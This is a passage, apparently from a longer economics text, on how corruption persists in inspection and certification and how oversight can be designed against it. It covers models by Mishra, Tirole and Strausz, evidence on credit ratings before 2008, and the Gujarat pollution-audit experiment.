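Inspectors' skills can also depend on how most firms behave. *Incentives, Norms and the Persistence of Corruption* (Mishra, 2004) considers an inspector who can put effort into learning to tell polluting factories from clean ones. An inspector who wrongly reports a clean factory has to pay a penalty. This risk is greatest when most factories are clean, so learning is most worthwhile then. If most factories pollute, even an inspector who can't tell them apart will rarely accuse a clean one, and so has less reason to learn. Clean factories then get less protection from false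 accusations, which makes it less attractive to be clean. A country can settle into either pattern with the same fines and rewards.

Mishra also asks whether a few honest people could change a corrupt group. In his example, three people meet at random to share a resource, and any two colluders among them team up against the third. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a victim of collusion gets 10, and three colluders waste 10 by fighting over the resource. An honest person who meets two colluders gets 10, while a colluder in that position would get 30, so anyone who imitates the most successful people will collude. In an honest group, a lone colluder gets a third of the 100, like everyone else, and two colluders who meet get 45 each. Corruption can therefore spread in an honest group more easily than honesty can return to a corrupt one.

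Mishra admits that the result relies on measuring success only in money. People may stay honest because they value others' respect, and collusion would also do badly if it wasted most of the resource. Mishra adds that models of this kind can't explain why one society reached the bad equilibrium and another the good one.

### A profession's bad name

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) offers an explanation based on a group's history. People who deal with a member of a group know little about that person's past, so they also judge the person by how the group has behaved. In the published abstract, such stereotypes result from "history dependence rather than from a multiplicity of equilibria". The 1993 working paper shows how both ideas can hold. Honest and corrupt patterns can both last under the same conditions, but a profession with a corrupt past may be unable to reach the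 honest one.

Suppose insurers hire 100 inspectors for either important or routine work. Forty would never sell a false certificate, ten always do, and the other 50 do so when it is profitable. Each year, one in ten inspectors leaves, and a newcomer of the same type replaces them. An insurer who checks an inspector's past discovers any earlier cheating half the time. She gives him important work only if she is at least 80% sure he is honest.

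If the 50 undecided inspectors behave honestly, 90 inspectors are honest. Of the ten cheats, an average of 5.5 appear to have a clean record because they are new or the insurer missed their past cheating. An inspector who looks clean therefore has a 90/95.5, or 94%, chance of being honest, and insurers trust him. If the undecided inspectors all cheat, there are 40 honest inspectors and 33 cheats who look clean. An inspector who looks clean then has only a 40/73, or 55%, chance of being honest, and insurers trust no inspector.

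Inspectors gain more from honesty when they are trusted, because trust brings important work that they could lose by cheating. Suppose this work earns an inspector an extra 50 a year and false certificates earn him 10. If he cheats, he will lose the important work half the time from next year onwards, which costs him 25 a year on average. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 90% chance of still having the job next year, he values next year's income at 0.81 of this year's. Cheating every year is then worth 10 / 0.19 ≈ 53, but the work he loses is worth 25 × 0.81 / 0.19 ≈ 107, so honesty pays better. Where nobody trusts inspectors, an honest one gives up the 53 without getting any important work in return.

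Now suppose this profession has always been honest, until for one year the bribes become so large that all 50 undecided inspectors take them. The next year bribes return to normal, but these inspectors keep cheating because insurers may find out about their past anyway. Even if every undecided newcomer stays honest, insurers won't trust a clean record again until the eighth year, when enough of the old inspectors have left. For a newcomer in the first year who foresees this, seven years without trust reduce the present value of honesty from 107 to about 30, less than the 53 he can earn by cheating. So he cheats. Next year's newcomers face the same choice, so the profession stays corrupt even after everyone involved in the original scandal has retired.

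This also explains why short crackdowns can fail. If the authorities prevented all cheating for two years, newcomers would have clean records but could still expect five more years of suspicion. Honesty would be worth 46 to them, still less than 53. After a three-year crackdown, it would be worth 57, and newcomers would have reason to stay honest if they expected the others to do so. In Tirole's model, one bad year is enough for corruption to take hold, but it disappears only after a minimum number of clean years. He suggests that such an asymmetry may be common, but presents it as an example, not a general law.

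Persuading everyone to expect honesty would be enough to end corruption among the 100 auditors with the overstretched oversight body, but it would not work for these inspectors, because many of them have a corrupt past and insurers are right to be suspicious.

Tirole points out that the suspicion depends on insurers not knowing how long an inspector has been in the job. If they could see that someone joined after the scandal, they would compare him only with other newcomers, of whom 90% would be honest, and could trust him at once. A public register with the date of every inspector's licence might therefore help a disgraced profession more than another year of raids would. Raising turnover from 10% to 30% of inspectors a year would end suspicion after two years, but newcomers would still do slightly better by cheating because they would expect shorter careers.

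### Evidence from real enforcement

The clearest test of a tipping point would be a temporary increase in enforcement. Cheating should return soon after the extra inspectors leave if honesty depends only on current conditions, but not if the market has tipped. A lasting improvement would not by itself prove that the market had tipped, because the campaign might have removed the worst offenders or taught firms how to comply.

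Some evidence suggests that norms can outlast a change of rules. *Importing Corruption Culture from Overseas* uses confidential audit data from the US tax authority to compare corporations under the same American law. Those whose owners came from countries with higher corruption norms evaded more tax, particularly if the corporations were small. When the United States tightened enforcement in the mid-2000s, compliance rose, but less among these corporations. This supports Çule and Fulton's emphasis on culture, although the companies may have differed in other ways, such as how much of their business they did in cash. The finding doesn't show that a market can tip, since owners who learned their habits abroad might keep them whatever their American competitors do.

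Majeed (2025), in *Why Institutions Endure*, describes successful transformations of corrupt institutions as rare and limited to outliers such as Singapore, South Korea and Botswana. If a short crackdown were usually enough to end corruption, more countries would probably have succeeded, though some governments profit from corruption and don't want to end it. A profession with a few hundred licensed auditors should be easier to change than a country, provided the body running the crackdown is honest.

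## When reputation keeps a certifier honest

Newcomers to a disgraced profession may cheat because nobody will trust them even if they are honest. A certifier that buyers know by name can build a reputation separate from the profession's, which it could lose by selling a false certificate. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out when that loss is large enough to make a certifier refuse bribes.

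### Selling the top grade

In each period of Strausz's model, a new producer arrives with one product to sell. Its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers would pay a price equal to the quality if they knew it. Only the producer knows it, so without a certifier every product sells for the average, 0.5.

A certifier can inspect the product at a cost c and announce its exact quality for a fee p. If the fee is 0.25, producers whose quality is at least 0.5 buy a certificate. The rest sell without one, and buyers pay them 0.25, the average quality of products between 0 and 0.5. A producer with quality 0.5 ends up with 0.25 either way. In general, a share 1 − 2p of producers buy a certificate, so an honest certifier earns (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period on average.

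The certifier can also offer a producer the top grade without inspecting anything. A product that would have sold for p without a certificate then sells for 1, so its producer will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. Let k again be the share of a bribe's value that reaches the recipient. After the sale, buyers discover the true quality. If the certificate was false, they never believe the certifier again, and it loses all its future income. The certifier therefore stays honest if

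discount factor ≥ k(1 − p) / [k(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

The table assumes that inspection is free (c = 0) and that no part of a bribe goes to waste (k = 1).

| Fee | Producers who buy a certificate | Honest income per period | Largest bribe | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.90 | 0.918 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| 0.293 | 41% | 0.121 | 0.707 | 0.854 |
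| 0.40 | 20% | 0.080 | 0.60 | 0.882 |

At a fee of 0.25, the discount factor needed to keep the certifier honest falls to 0.75 if half of each bribe is wasted. It rises to 0.909 if an inspection costs 0.1, because honest work then earns the certifier less.

Certifiers may also skip inspections just to save money. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that ran 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, mainly to cut costs. The German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in January 2002.

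### Why cheap audits are the easiest to corrupt

A low fee makes honesty less profitable, because the certifier earns less from each future client. It also makes a false grade more valuable. When certificates are cheap, most producers buy one, so buyers assume that a product without one is very poor. At a fee of 0.10, they pay only 0.10 for such a product, and its producer would pay up to 0.90 for the top grade. An honest certifier earns the same income at a fee of 0.10 as at 0.40, but it needs more patience to stay honest at 0.10 because the bribe is larger.

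If the fee only covers the cost of inspection, the certifier makes no profit from honest work, so it won't stay honest at any discount factor below 1. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were paid even less than the cost of inspection.

A certifier with no competitors would normally charge 0.25, the fee that earns it the most from honest certification. Strausz finds that this fee may still be too low to keep the certifier honest. If the discount factor is 0.855, it stays honest only if it charges slightly more, because the increase barely reduces its honest income but clearly reduces the bribe. The difference is tiny in this example, so the danger of very low fees matters more in practice.

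### Why honesty favours a single certifier

At a discount factor of 0.9, any fee between about 0.131 and 0.425 can keep a single certifier honest. Certifiers competing on price will undercut one another until the fee reaches 0.131. Nobody can profitably charge less, because buyers know that such a certifier would sell its grades. At that fee, a certifier needs the income from every future client to stay honest, so only one can survive. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several.

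Sharing the market weakens the incentive to stay honest at higher fees too. Suppose two certifiers charge 0.25 and take clients in turn. Each waits two periods for its next client, so the discount factor needed to keep it honest rises from 0.857 to 0.926. At a discount factor of 0.9, a single certifier would be honest, but two sharing the market would both take bribes.

The same reasoning explains why producers use an outside certifier instead of vouching for their own goods. If ten producers take turns selling, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.960 to keep its word about quality. A single certifier that serves all ten needs only 0.854, because it earns future income from all of them but can sell only one false grade before buyers find out.

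A certifier's honesty depends on how often clients come as well as on how patient it is. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a certifier with one client a year can be honest, but one with a client every two years can't be honest at any fee, because it values a dollar from the next client at only 81 cents today. Markets with few firms to certify, such as frontier AI, therefore need some other safeguard.

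Strausz's model leaves out a drawback of having only one certifier. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) point out in *The Credit Ratings Game* that customers who catch a monopolist lying have no other certifier to switch to. They may keep using it, and a certifier that expects this has less reason to be honest.

### Why distrust can be self-confirming

Suppose a certifier charges 0.25 and has a discount factor of 0.95. If buyers trust it, its future income of 0.125 per period is worth 0.125 × 0.95 / 0.05 ≈ 2.4 today, over three times the largest bribe. It therefore refuses bribes, and buyers are right to trust it.

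If buyers believe nothing the same certifier announces, no producer will pay for its certificates. It then has no future income to protect and would lose nothing by selling a false grade, so the buyers' distrust is justified too. An honest certifier cannot easily escape this position, because without clients it cannot show that its grades are accurate. Strausz avoids the problem by assuming that buyers trust a certifier until they have a reason not to. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, acknowledge that their model always has an equilibrium in which nobody uses the certifier.

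Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) find that a credit rating agency can improve its reputation by issuing unfavourable ratings that the borrower neither requested nor paid for, since these show investors that it resists the temptation to inflate ratings. But the agency can also threaten borrowers with such ratings if they refuse to buy a rating, which lets it charge higher fees. This resembles the inspector who threatens an honest firm with a bad report.

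In Strausz's model, distrust at least ends bribery, because nobody pays for a grade that buyers ignore. But if the law bars a heater company from selling heaters without a certificate, the company will pay for one even if no customer believes it, and the certifier can stay in business without public trust.

### How soon buyers learn the truth

Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate immediately after the sale. At a fee of 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, the certifier refuses a bribe of 0.75 because it would lose future income worth 1.125. If buyers discovered only half of all false certificates, the expected loss would be 0.56 and the certifier would take the bribe. It would need a discount factor of 0.923 to stay honest, or 0.984 if buyers discovered only one in ten.

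A delay in detection has a similar effect. If buyers need an extra year to discover the cheating, the loss shrinks from 1.125 to 1.01. The certifier can also sell another top grade in the meantime, since it will lose its reputation anyway. Half of all producers would pay 0.75 for one, so this chance is worth about 0.34 today. Adding the original bribe brings the gain from cheating to 1.09, which exceeds the loss.

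Cheating by safety certifiers can be hard to detect, which is a serious problem if reputation is supposed to keep them honest. A valve that sticks in one heater out of 200 may not hurt anyone for years, and when it does, the owner may blame the installation. Honest certifiers also pass faulty products by mistake. If buyers cannot tell these mistakes from bribery, they may have to abandon some honest certifiers to deter dishonest ones. Strausz expects this to happen in a version of his model where buyers detect cheating imperfectly.

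He also argues that certifiers generally seem able to resist bribes, because documented cases are relatively rare. But side deals that stay secret are never documented, so a small number of known cases could mean that reputation works, or that buyers seldom discover false certificates, as they must for reputation to work.

### Clients who return and clients who shop around

Each producer in Strausz's model appears only once, so unlike real firms, none can punish an honest certifier by taking away future business. After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States. Strausz warns that this may have made bribes more tempting by reducing the future income an honest auditor could expect. Coffee's point that clients can quietly cancel consulting work suggests the opposite.

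Whether consulting income encourages leniency or honesty depends on who can take it away. Suppose consulting for a client is worth 50 to an auditor. An unfavorable report would certainly end the contract, while a false clean report has only a 10% chance of being exposed and ending it. Honesty then costs the auditor 50 and lying costs it 5 on average, so the consulting encourages leniency. It would encourage honesty only if exposure were likely and the client could not easily dismiss the auditor.

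A firm can also exploit honest auditors by approaching several and publishing only the best result. In the earlier example with 1,000 products, an honest auditor passed 10% of the 200 unsafe ones. If each firm can try three such auditors whose mistakes are unrelated, an unsafe product has a 27% chance of passing at least once. About 800 safe products and 54 unsafe ones then get a certificate, so the unsafe products' share of certificates rises from under 3% to over 6%.

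### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis were a large-scale test of these ideas. Rating agencies graded collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds sold to investors in slices with different levels of risk. The safest slices usually received the top grade, AAA. The issuer paid for the rating, typically only if it chose to publish it. The agencies argued that their reputations kept them honest.

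In the model of Bolton and colleagues, an agency inflates a rating if its fee exceeds the damage it expects to its reputation. Suppose the fee is 10 and an agency caught lying loses future profits worth 100. Investors can discover the lie only if the product defaults. If a bad product has a 20% chance of default, lying costs the agency 20 on average, so it tells the truth. If a boom cuts the chance of default to 5%, lying costs only 5 and the agency inflates the rating. The temptation also grows when more investors trust ratings without question, because issuers can then profit more from a good rating.

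Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies can serve the market less well than one, because issuers can choose the higher rating. Large clients also make inflating ratings more tempting, and the market had many of them. According to SEC figures they cite, twelve banks and other arrangers supplied 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An agency that annoyed one of them could lose a substantial part of its business.

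Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products bring in most of its income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. A good reputation can protect an agency when a product it rated highly fails. Suppose 5% of an honest agency's top-rated products fail and 20% of a dishonest one's do. Investors who are 99% sure that an agency is honest will still be 96% sure after one failure. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, argue that the value of a reputation also changes with fees, default risks and expectations about the future.

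There is good evidence that ratings were too generous. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared one agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of its own model. On average, the agency gave AAA to a share of each CDO that was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied, and it adjusted the share upward in 84% of cases. Among the fifth of CDOs for which the model allowed the least AAA, the adjustments raised the average share from 42.6% to 69.4%. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, which suggests that analysts did not have good reasons to depart from the model. Without the adjustments, and under the agency's stated default standards, the AAA slices would have earned BBB on average, a much lower grade.

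A comparison within one agency comes closer to isolating the effect of commercial pressure. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* examined 355 CDOs that two teams had assessed with the same model within 180 days of each other. The ratings team dealt with the banks, while the surveillance team monitored the products afterwards. The surveillance team rated the underlying assets at least one rating step lower than the ratings team did in 36.8% of cases, and at least one step higher in 9.9%. It also assumed that defaults were more likely to happen together, and this difference predicted later downgrades.

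By the surveillance team's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for the grade. The agency had not downgraded those slices by the time of the first surveillance report. Changes in the underlying assets or the market do not seem to explain the gap between the teams. The results are consistent with a conflict of interest, but they don't show whether the ratings team knew it was being too generous, and they contain no evidence of an explicit bribe.

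Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, asked whether issuers had picked the best of several honest ratings or agencies had lowered their standards to match a rival. CDOs with two AAA ratings did worse than those with one, although investors had paid extra for them. They should have done better if the agencies had kept to their standards. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P raised its own figure by about 7%. When the positions were reversed, Moody's raised its figure by about 3.5%. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one deal, and that the banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

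The evidence on competition is more mixed for other products. Griffin and colleagues cite one study that found competition from the agency Fitch lowered the quality of corporate bond ratings, and another that found competition from an agency paid by investors raised it. So competition may do less harm when the rival isn't paid by issuers.

The rating agencies also escaped the punishment that Strausz's model relies on. Bolton and colleagues noted in 2010 that no rating agency had suffered anything like the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Investors could not simply abandon the agencies, partly because financial regulations referred to their ratings. The SEC's system of officially recognising agencies had also kept out new competitors, and for years the SEC recognised only three.

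### Vaguer grades

A certifier can make bribes less attractive by revealing less about quality. Suppose the certifier in Strausz's model stops announcing exact quality and only reports whether a product reaches 0.5. Products that pass sell for 0.75 on average, and the rest for 0.25. At a fee of 0.25, the same producers buy a certificate as before, and the certifier earns the same income from honest certification. But a false pass is worth only 0.50 to a producer, compared with 0.75 for a false top grade before, so the minimum discount factor at which the certifier stays honest falls from 0.857 to 0.80.

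In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner reach a similar conclusion using a model where producers can invest in quality and the certifier can choose an imprecise test. A patient certifier can reveal everything and stay honest. A less patient one, with an intermediate discount factor, stays honest only if its results are imprecise, so a law requiring full disclosure could destroy the market. The threat of bribery can even increase investment in quality in their model, though they caution that this result is not general.

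This argument for vagueness is weaker for safety certificates than for credit grades. A pass mark hides how far a heater exceeds the standard, but an imprecise test may let some dangerous heaters pass. Simplifying the public grade therefore makes more sense than making the test less accurate.

### A reputation for leniency

Strausz assumes that a certifier benefits from a reputation for accuracy, but some clients may prefer one that makes mistakes. Suppose 50 heater companies make good heaters, which buyers value at 100, and 50 make worthless ones. Applying for a certificate costs 20, and a good company could earn 40 elsewhere instead. Buyers pay the average value of the heaters that pass.

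If the certifier catches 90% of bad heaters, the companies that make them don't apply, because a one-in-ten chance of selling for 100 is not worth 20. Only the 50 good companies apply. If it catches 60%, all 100 companies apply. Fifty good heaters and 20 bad ones pass, so the price is about 71, and both kinds of company do better than if they had not applied. If the certifier catches only 10%, the price falls to about 53, so the good companies leave and the certificate becomes worthless. The certifier therefore earns most when it is neither very strict nor very lenient.

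Bouvard and Levy show that a certifier with a very good reputation may deliberately become less accurate to attract weaker clients. This can happen even though clients in their model pay the same fee whether or not they pass, so the certifier earns no more from a client that passes. They quote Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president of Moody's, who described a strategy of building a culture that was "supposed to be 'business-friendly'". His account suggests something similar happened in practice, although issuers usually paid Moody's only for ratings they used, which gave Moody's a more direct reason to be lenient.

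Competition can ease or worsen this problem. If each firm can use only one certifier, good firms choose the most accurate one and bad firms follow them, so certifiers compete to be accurate. If firms can cheaply collect several certificates, they tend to apply to all the certifiers, and a strict one deters clients that the others would also have served. Each certifier then gains from being less accurate than it would be if it were the only one. The CDO market was closer to the second case, since Griffin and colleagues found that about 85% of the AAA capital rated by Moody's or S&P had ratings from both.

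## Changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor

Reputation did not keep the rating agencies strict, partly because the banks that needed good ratings chose and paid the agencies. An oversight body can choose and pay the auditor in the firm's place, and it can also check the auditor's work. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to study pollution auditors.

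### The ordinary audits

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons and measured its air and water pollution. The rules required audit teams to get a new licence every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the Board strike off auditors for false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings.

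Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). An honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. The Board considered the audits useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Industry had gone to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the Board never followed up on the reports.

### What the experiment changed

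The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the ordinary rules.

In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to accept. A central pool raised by the researchers for the study paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.

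In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

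### How much the audits improved

At the ordinary plants, back-checks found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while auditors reported about 85%. By this measure, 29% of ordinary audits falsely reported compliance. The gap was widest for airborne particles from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit and back-checks found 59%.

The auditors' particle readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

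| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

The true readings, taken in the back-checks, don't cluster in the same way, which rules out the innocent explanation that plants cleaned up just enough to comply. Very low readings were also more common in the back-checks than in the audits. Some auditors apparently avoided the cost of sampling by writing down a figure slightly under the limit, even for some clean plants.

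The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The cluster of readings remaining in the table's bottom row shows that some false reports persisted.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, gives this as a fall of 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

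The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the Board threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. More truthful audits reduced pollution almost entirely at plants where the regulator was likely to act on them.

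The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions, including an incomplete estimate of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### The same auditors under both systems

More honest auditors might have been keener to join the new system, which would have made it look better than it was. To test this, the researchers looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The difference across all auditors was 15 points.

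The comparison also rules out higher income as the reason auditors became more honest, since the extra money would have affected their work at all plants. A stricter version, which subtracts the true pollution at each plant, gives a similar result, but it covers so few audits that chance could plausibly explain the result.

### Which part of the package worked

The plants in the new system got all of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and the researchers expected some of them to fail alone. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Higher pay without back-checks would let auditors keep the extra money and continue to invent readings. Back-checks might achieve little if auditors still depended on plants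 to rehire them.

Some evidence suggests that two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks, made auditors' reports more accurate. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, after falling through the first year. This comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked at an ordinary plant also reported more accurately at other ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

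The experiment did not fix other weaknesses in the audits. Plants knew the date of each audit visit, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day and switch it off later. About 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in the first year, and the researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants. The experiment lasted two years, which may be too short for auditors and back-checkers to begin colluding.

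### What Gujarat did next

In 2012 the Board approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks, but it needed the High Court's permission to change the scheme, which the court had created. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the Board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so that neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price.

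Four years later, the Board still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks. Its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the Board had adopted only the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. Lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. It is therefore hard to tell from Gujarat's experience whether random assignment and fixed fees work without back-checks, because finding out requires back-checks.

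The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the new system but did not adopt it. Neither had an existing group of auditors or a court order requiring audits. India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in 2025, which call for random assignment, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) says industries can also hire auditors themselves, and the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from payment. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report normally prevails. A plant that faces an honest auditor might therefore try to bribe the official.

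### A second auditor

Kofman and Lawarree's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, from external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. It proposes using the threat of an external audit to keep internal auditors honest.

Suppose a report of a bad valve would cost a heater company 100 and that half of any bribe is wasted. The oversight body sends an external auditor to one in five companies that receive a clean report. If this auditor finds the bad valve, the company loses the 100 after all and the first inspector pays a fine of 200. The company would therefore pay at most 80 for the inspector's silence. That is worth 40 to the inspector, the same as the average fine, so a bribe cannot leave both better off. If an external audit costs 60, this protection costs an average of 12 per company with a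 clean report, and the oversight body does not have to reward the inspector for reporting a bad valve.

Kofman and Lawarree also find that a higher penalty for the manager increases the bribe he may offer. If a bad report cost the heater company 200 instead of 100, the external auditor would have to visit one company in three.

External auditors can take bribes too, but two corruptible inspectors can be harder to bribe than one. Suppose both see the bad valve, and the oversight body promises 25 to an inspector who reports a fault that the other has hidden, and fines the one who hid it. To keep both quiet, the company has to pay each of them 50, and the total of 100 equals its whole loss. If both report the valve, neither earns the reward, so the oversight body pays only for the extra inspection. The scheme fails if the two inspectors learn to trust each other and decide together how much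 to charge for silence.

### Separate regulators

An oversight body can also divide its work so that no single official knows everything about a firm. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that this separation can protect against capture, because each regulator has less discretion and has to bargain with the firm without knowing what the other has found.

Suppose one regulator inspects a heater's valves and another inspects its burners, and the company loses 100 if either reports a fault. When one regulator finds a fault, there is a 40% chance that the other has found one too. A single regulator in charge of both would know that its silence was worth 100 and could demand that much every time. Separate regulators don't know what the other has found, but each does best to demand 100, because the other will have found nothing 60% of the time. If both have found faults, the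 two bribes would cost the company more than the 100 it stands to lose, so it pays neither and both faults come to light. This exposes a quarter of all faulty heaters, including every heater with two faults, whereas the single regulator would have exposed none.

Separation has drawbacks even if nobody is corrupt. Each regulator may assume that the other has dealt with a problem, and information may not get from one to the other, as happened inside the FAA with Boeing's change to MCAS. An honest company also faces two officials who could threaten to delay its certificate.

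### Secretly varied pay

Ortner and Chassang study random incentives in the form of secret differences in inspectors' pay. An inspector who hides a fault loses his pay if the oversight body finds out, so a well-paid inspector demands a larger bribe.

Suppose a heater company saves 30 by fitting a bad valve but loses 100 if the inspector reports it. The inspector receives the full value of any bribe, and the oversight body discovers one cover-up in five. If his job pays 150 more than he could earn elsewhere and he would lose it if caught, he expects to lose 30 by lying, so he won't accept a bribe of less than 30. A bribe that large would use up everything the company saved, so it has no reason to fit the bad valve.

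The oversight body could pay every inspector this premium of 150. But it would be just as effective to pay it to a secret 30% of inspectors and nothing extra to the rest. A company with a bad valve could offer a tiny bribe, which 70% of inspectors would accept. The other 30% would report the valve, so the company would lose 30 on average. Or it could offer 30, which would satisfy everyone. Both options use up what it saved on the valve. Let G be the company's gain from the bad valve, L its loss from a report, and q the chance of discovering a cover-up. The average premium per inspector is then:

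Same premium for everyone: G / q = 30 / 0.2 = 150

Premium for a secret share G / L: (G / q) × (G / L) = 150 × 0.3 = 45

Spreading premiums over a range of amounts, in the best proportions, would reduce the average to about 25. Ortner and Chassang compare the idea to an undercover operation in New York, where police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. A contractor could not tell which inspectors would be hard to corrupt.

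The company must not be able to find out what an inspector earns, because a badly paid inspector who can show his payslip can prove that he will accept a small bribe. A company that meets the same inspector every year may also learn how large a bribe he will accept.

Varied pay can even make bribery easier if inspectors already differ in how much they dislike lying. Suppose that 9% of inspectors would lie for a net gain of 30, 25% for a gain of 50, and 49% for a gain of 70. If every inspector can expect to lose 20 in pay by lying, a bribe of 70 leaves a net gain of 50, and 25% accept it. If half can expect to lose nothing and the other half 40, then 49% of the first half and 9% of the second accept the same bribe, or 29% overall. The oversight body would need to know a lot about how much its inspectors dislike lying before it could predict whether varying their pay would reduce bribery or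 increase it.

The number of reported faults alone doesn't show whether a change has worked, because it depends on both how many faults there are and how often inspectors report them. In Gujarat, auditors in the new system reported more pollution even though the plants had become cleaner. Ortner and Chassang suggest starting with small changes. If inspectors on a new pay scheme report more faults while companies are still behaving as before, a small move towards that scheme should reduce the number of offences.

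### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

Employees of the firm or the auditor may know about a hidden fault without being part of any deal to conceal it. Offering them a reward for proof raises the amount the company must pay to keep them quiet. Suppose five engineers know about the bad valve, and the oversight body offers 10 to the first who proves it. If half of each bribe is wasted, the company has to spend 20 per engineer to match the reward, or 100 in total, which is as much as it would lose from a report. With a single inspector, the reward had to be 50 to have the same effect.

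But an engineer who expects to lose a job worth 200 will not speak up for a reward of 10. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies how an oversight body should use complaints when firms can threaten to punish likely whistleblowers. If the body investigates only after a complaint, the firm can infer from any investigation that somebody talked. The paper concludes that the body has to make its investigations depend less closely on complaints.

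For example, suppose the body receives complaints about ten out of 100 heater companies. If it investigates only those ten, each knows it has a whistleblower. If it also investigates 18 of the others at random, the chance that a company under investigation has a whistleblower is only 36%. The company might then fire a loyal engineer by mistake. The 18 extra investigations cost money and may find nothing. They also protect the whistleblower poorly if only one person could have known about the fault, or if the body oversees so few companies that it rarely investigates any without a complaint.

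### Mandatory rotation

Rotation forces a company to change auditors after a fixed period, which limits how much future income an auditor can lose by displeasing the company. In the example based on DeAngelo's theory, an auditor always had 45 at stake. If the law required a change every three years, the same competition would lead to fees of about 68 in the first year and 78 in the other two. The auditor would have about 32 at stake in the first year, 17 in the second and nothing in the third. The company's costs would rise from the equivalent of 65 a year to about 78, because a new auditor would have to learn its business every three years.

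Three former chairmen of the SEC supported mandatory rotation after the Enron scandal, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Rotation alone is not enough, because false reporting was common in Gujarat even though the original scheme there limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant. An auditor in its third year could expect no more fees from that plant for the time being, but a reputation for leniency could still bring it other clients.

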